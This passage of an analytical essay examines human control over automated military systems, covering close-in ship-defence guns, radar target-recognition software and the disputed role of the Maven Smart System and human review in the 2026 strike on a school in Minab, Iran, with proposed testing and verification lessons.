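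Some threats leave even less time than the Patriot crew had. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, close-range guns that defend ships and fire automatically once a person has switched them on. Operators set the speeds and angles of approach at which the gun may attack a target, and they can shut it down. Neither gun uses AI, and both will destroy a friendly aircraft that falls within the limits.

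Schraagen argues that such limits make human control possible. Bode and Watts consider the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use more decisive than earlier design choices. Their standard is reasonable for the Patriot when a crew could wait another half-minute for the track to change, but no operator can examine each shell that a close-in gun fires. Control of those guns consists mainly of deciding when to switch them on, what they may attack and how to keep friendly aircraft away.

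### Radar images of the ground

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images by combining radio echoes along the path of an aircraft or satellite, much as synthetic aperture sonar combines sound echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 260 studies of software that recognises vehicles, ships and aircraft in these images. Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed the classic design in 1993. As in mine hunting, it is a chain of programs, and a tank that an early stage discards never reaches the later stages.

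Zhou and colleagues write that using radar target recognition software in real operations "remains challenging" after five decades. They say it should handle new types of target, unfamiliar viewing conditions and other radars, even with few labelled examples. It should also keep working when a target changes shape, something hides part of it, or an enemy jams the radar. A mine can sink or gather weed, but an armoured vehicle can turn its turret, drive under trees or park so close to a building that their radar echoes overlap.

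High scores in familiar conditions are little evidence of how a system will perform in unfamiliar ones. Researchers have often used MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles. In its standard test, the training and test images show the same ten types of vehicle from elevation angles only two degrees apart, and networks have classified more than 99 per cent of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier survey of complete recognition systems relied mainly on settings like this, rather than cluttered cities or scenes with several targets.

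Radar also covers far more ground than sonar, which increases the number of false alarms. At the lower rate in the earlier radar example, one false alarm per eight square kilometres, a search of 10,000 square kilometres would produce 1,250 false alarms. Analysts could rule out many of them with a drone's camera, but if the drone took half an hour to arrive, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would be 20 kilometres away.

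### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported that a wall separated the two by 2016.

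American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Its computer-vision programs draw boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images, and analysts check the labels. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before.

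Officials and critics disagree about how much human review those targets received. Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days (DefenseScoop). CSIS argues that analysts' checks allow faster decisions without making them less rigorous. It cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, but it gives no figure for how often either group chose a wrong target.

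In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI for the strike. They said the base had probably been on a target list that analysts built over decades and military lawyers examined. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

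Critics doubt that such reviews amount to control. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to check their intelligence. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the military did not take all feasible precautions. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime.

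AI's role is also disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* states that Claude does not directly create targets. Maven could have ranked the site or matched a weapon to it without proposing it, but the public evidence does not establish even that. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry's findings.

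Both sides accept that the target data were out of date, which weakens both Cooper's assurance and the simplest criticism of AI. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the military missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. Reviewers could have spent two full days on the old record and still approved the strike. Haste may still explain why nobody obtained newer images. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes that reports attributed the lack of further checks to the fast pace of the war's first days.

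### Which lessons carry over

In all three cases, armed forces should measure the operator and the software together. Tests of the Patriot's radar alone would not have shown how a crew trained to trust it would respond to a friendly aircraft on the screen. The four criteria that Zhou and colleagues set for radar recognition (accuracy, generalisation, robustness and efficiency) describe the software but not the analyst.

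For planned strikes, testers could add outdated entries to an exercise target list, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and count how many the staff approve. To be 95 per cent confident that staff approve fewer than 1 per cent of such entries, testers would need to include about 300 and see none approved. A test of this size is realistic because a false database entry costs much less than a dummy mine. It would still tend to overstate how well the staff perform, because an exercise cannot reproduce the fatigue and fear of a real war.

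Testing in places held out of training applies most directly to radar recognition, but developers should also hold out whole types of vehicle, camouflage and radar. An air defence test needs an unfamiliar mix of traffic, with many friendly aircraft and some broken transponders. For target lists, separation in time matters most, so analysts could work from records several years old while testers judge their choices against recent images. None of these tests can cover everything an enemy will do after seeing the system in use. Schraagen also warns of the gap between a demonstration in ideal conditions and the messy conditions of war.

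A commander should require evidence from a second sensor before using force, as mine hunters do with a camera. In air defence, the second source is often a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so the lack of a reply was poor evidence that the aircraft was hostile. When only seconds remain, the system has to combine its sensors automatically or act on one. For a moving vehicle, a second image helps only if something has tracked the vehicle continuously since the first.

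At Minab, a second sensor would have helped only if it supplied current information. A recent satellite image could have shown the wall and the school's separate entrance, although a roof does not always show what a building is used for. The school also had a website. Two reports that repeat the same old database entry are one source, even if more people sign them. For buildings, the lesson should therefore be that identification requires independent and recent evidence, which may not come from a sensor.

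Recording who set the threshold matters most when people have the least time to intervene. The limits on a close-in gun replace a human decision about each target, so an inquiry needs to know who chose them and what evidence that person had. For a target list, which may have no numerical threshold, the equivalent record would show who added the building, who last verified it and how old that person's evidence was. An unnamed official told KEYT that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers. Such a record could help investigators trace those failures, but it would not have protected the school unless the software had blocked entries that were too old.

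The military should retest a recognition system after every retraining, whether it uses sonar or radar, and the tests should include old types of target that the new version may no longer recognize. Engineers do not retrain the Phalanx on new data, but they should retest it when they change its software or its limits. Replacing a whole model calls for a larger test. According to CSIS, suppliers must remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work because of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Maven may have about 80,000 users, and those who are used to how one model behaves may misinterpret the output of another.

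Retesting alone would not have prevented the Minab error, because the record was not updated when the building changed. A full test can also be impossible when an enemy introduces a new missile overnight. Commanders might then reasonably accept an update after a short trial, as long as they keep the old version available and narrow the conditions in which the new one may fire.

### When human review does harm

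Human review can make a system worse. An operator who checks only the software's mine reports will sometimes reject a real mine, and a commander who waits for a second opinion on an incoming missile may lose the ship. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the Minab error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although each crash gets more attention.

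If tested software makes fewer fatal errors than people do in the same conditions, requiring a human decision leads to more deaths. The Minab case does not provide that comparison, because nobody has shown what software would have recommended from the records available in February. Software also cannot use an analyst's note that never reached it. For radar recognition, Zhou and colleagues describe difficulties outside test conditions, which are a reason for caution. The case for letting software decide is strongest in close-in defence, where the range of threats is narrow, testers can fire realistic targets, and a human pause may be fatal.

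A targeting system that makes fewer errors per target can still cause more deaths if it makes strikes easier. Suppose people choose 100 targets a day and get two wrong, while a faster system chooses 1,000 and gets ten wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes per day rises fivefold. If the slower campaign would have hit the same 1,000 targets over ten days, however, the faster system halves the total number of wrong strikes. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, which suggests that commanders may use extra capacity just because they have it.

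A military can also use software to stop strikes. A program could compare recent images with those in the target file, search public records for schools and clinics, and block a strike until someone explains any discrepancy. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them. Lewis also wants forces to assess the effects after a strike, since they cannot otherwise tell whether a tool has reduced mistakes.

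The best way to combine an operator with recognition software depends on which error is worse. A mine-hunting crew worried about missed mines should keep every contact that either the operator or the software reports. A commander worried about killing civilians should strike only if both the human reviewer and the software find the target valid. If each wrongly accepts one invalid target in ten, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid target only one time in 100. If both rely on the same outdated record, they may still accept one in ten. Requiring both to agree will also delay strikes on some valid targets, which is usually acceptable for a building but not for a missile seconds from a ship.
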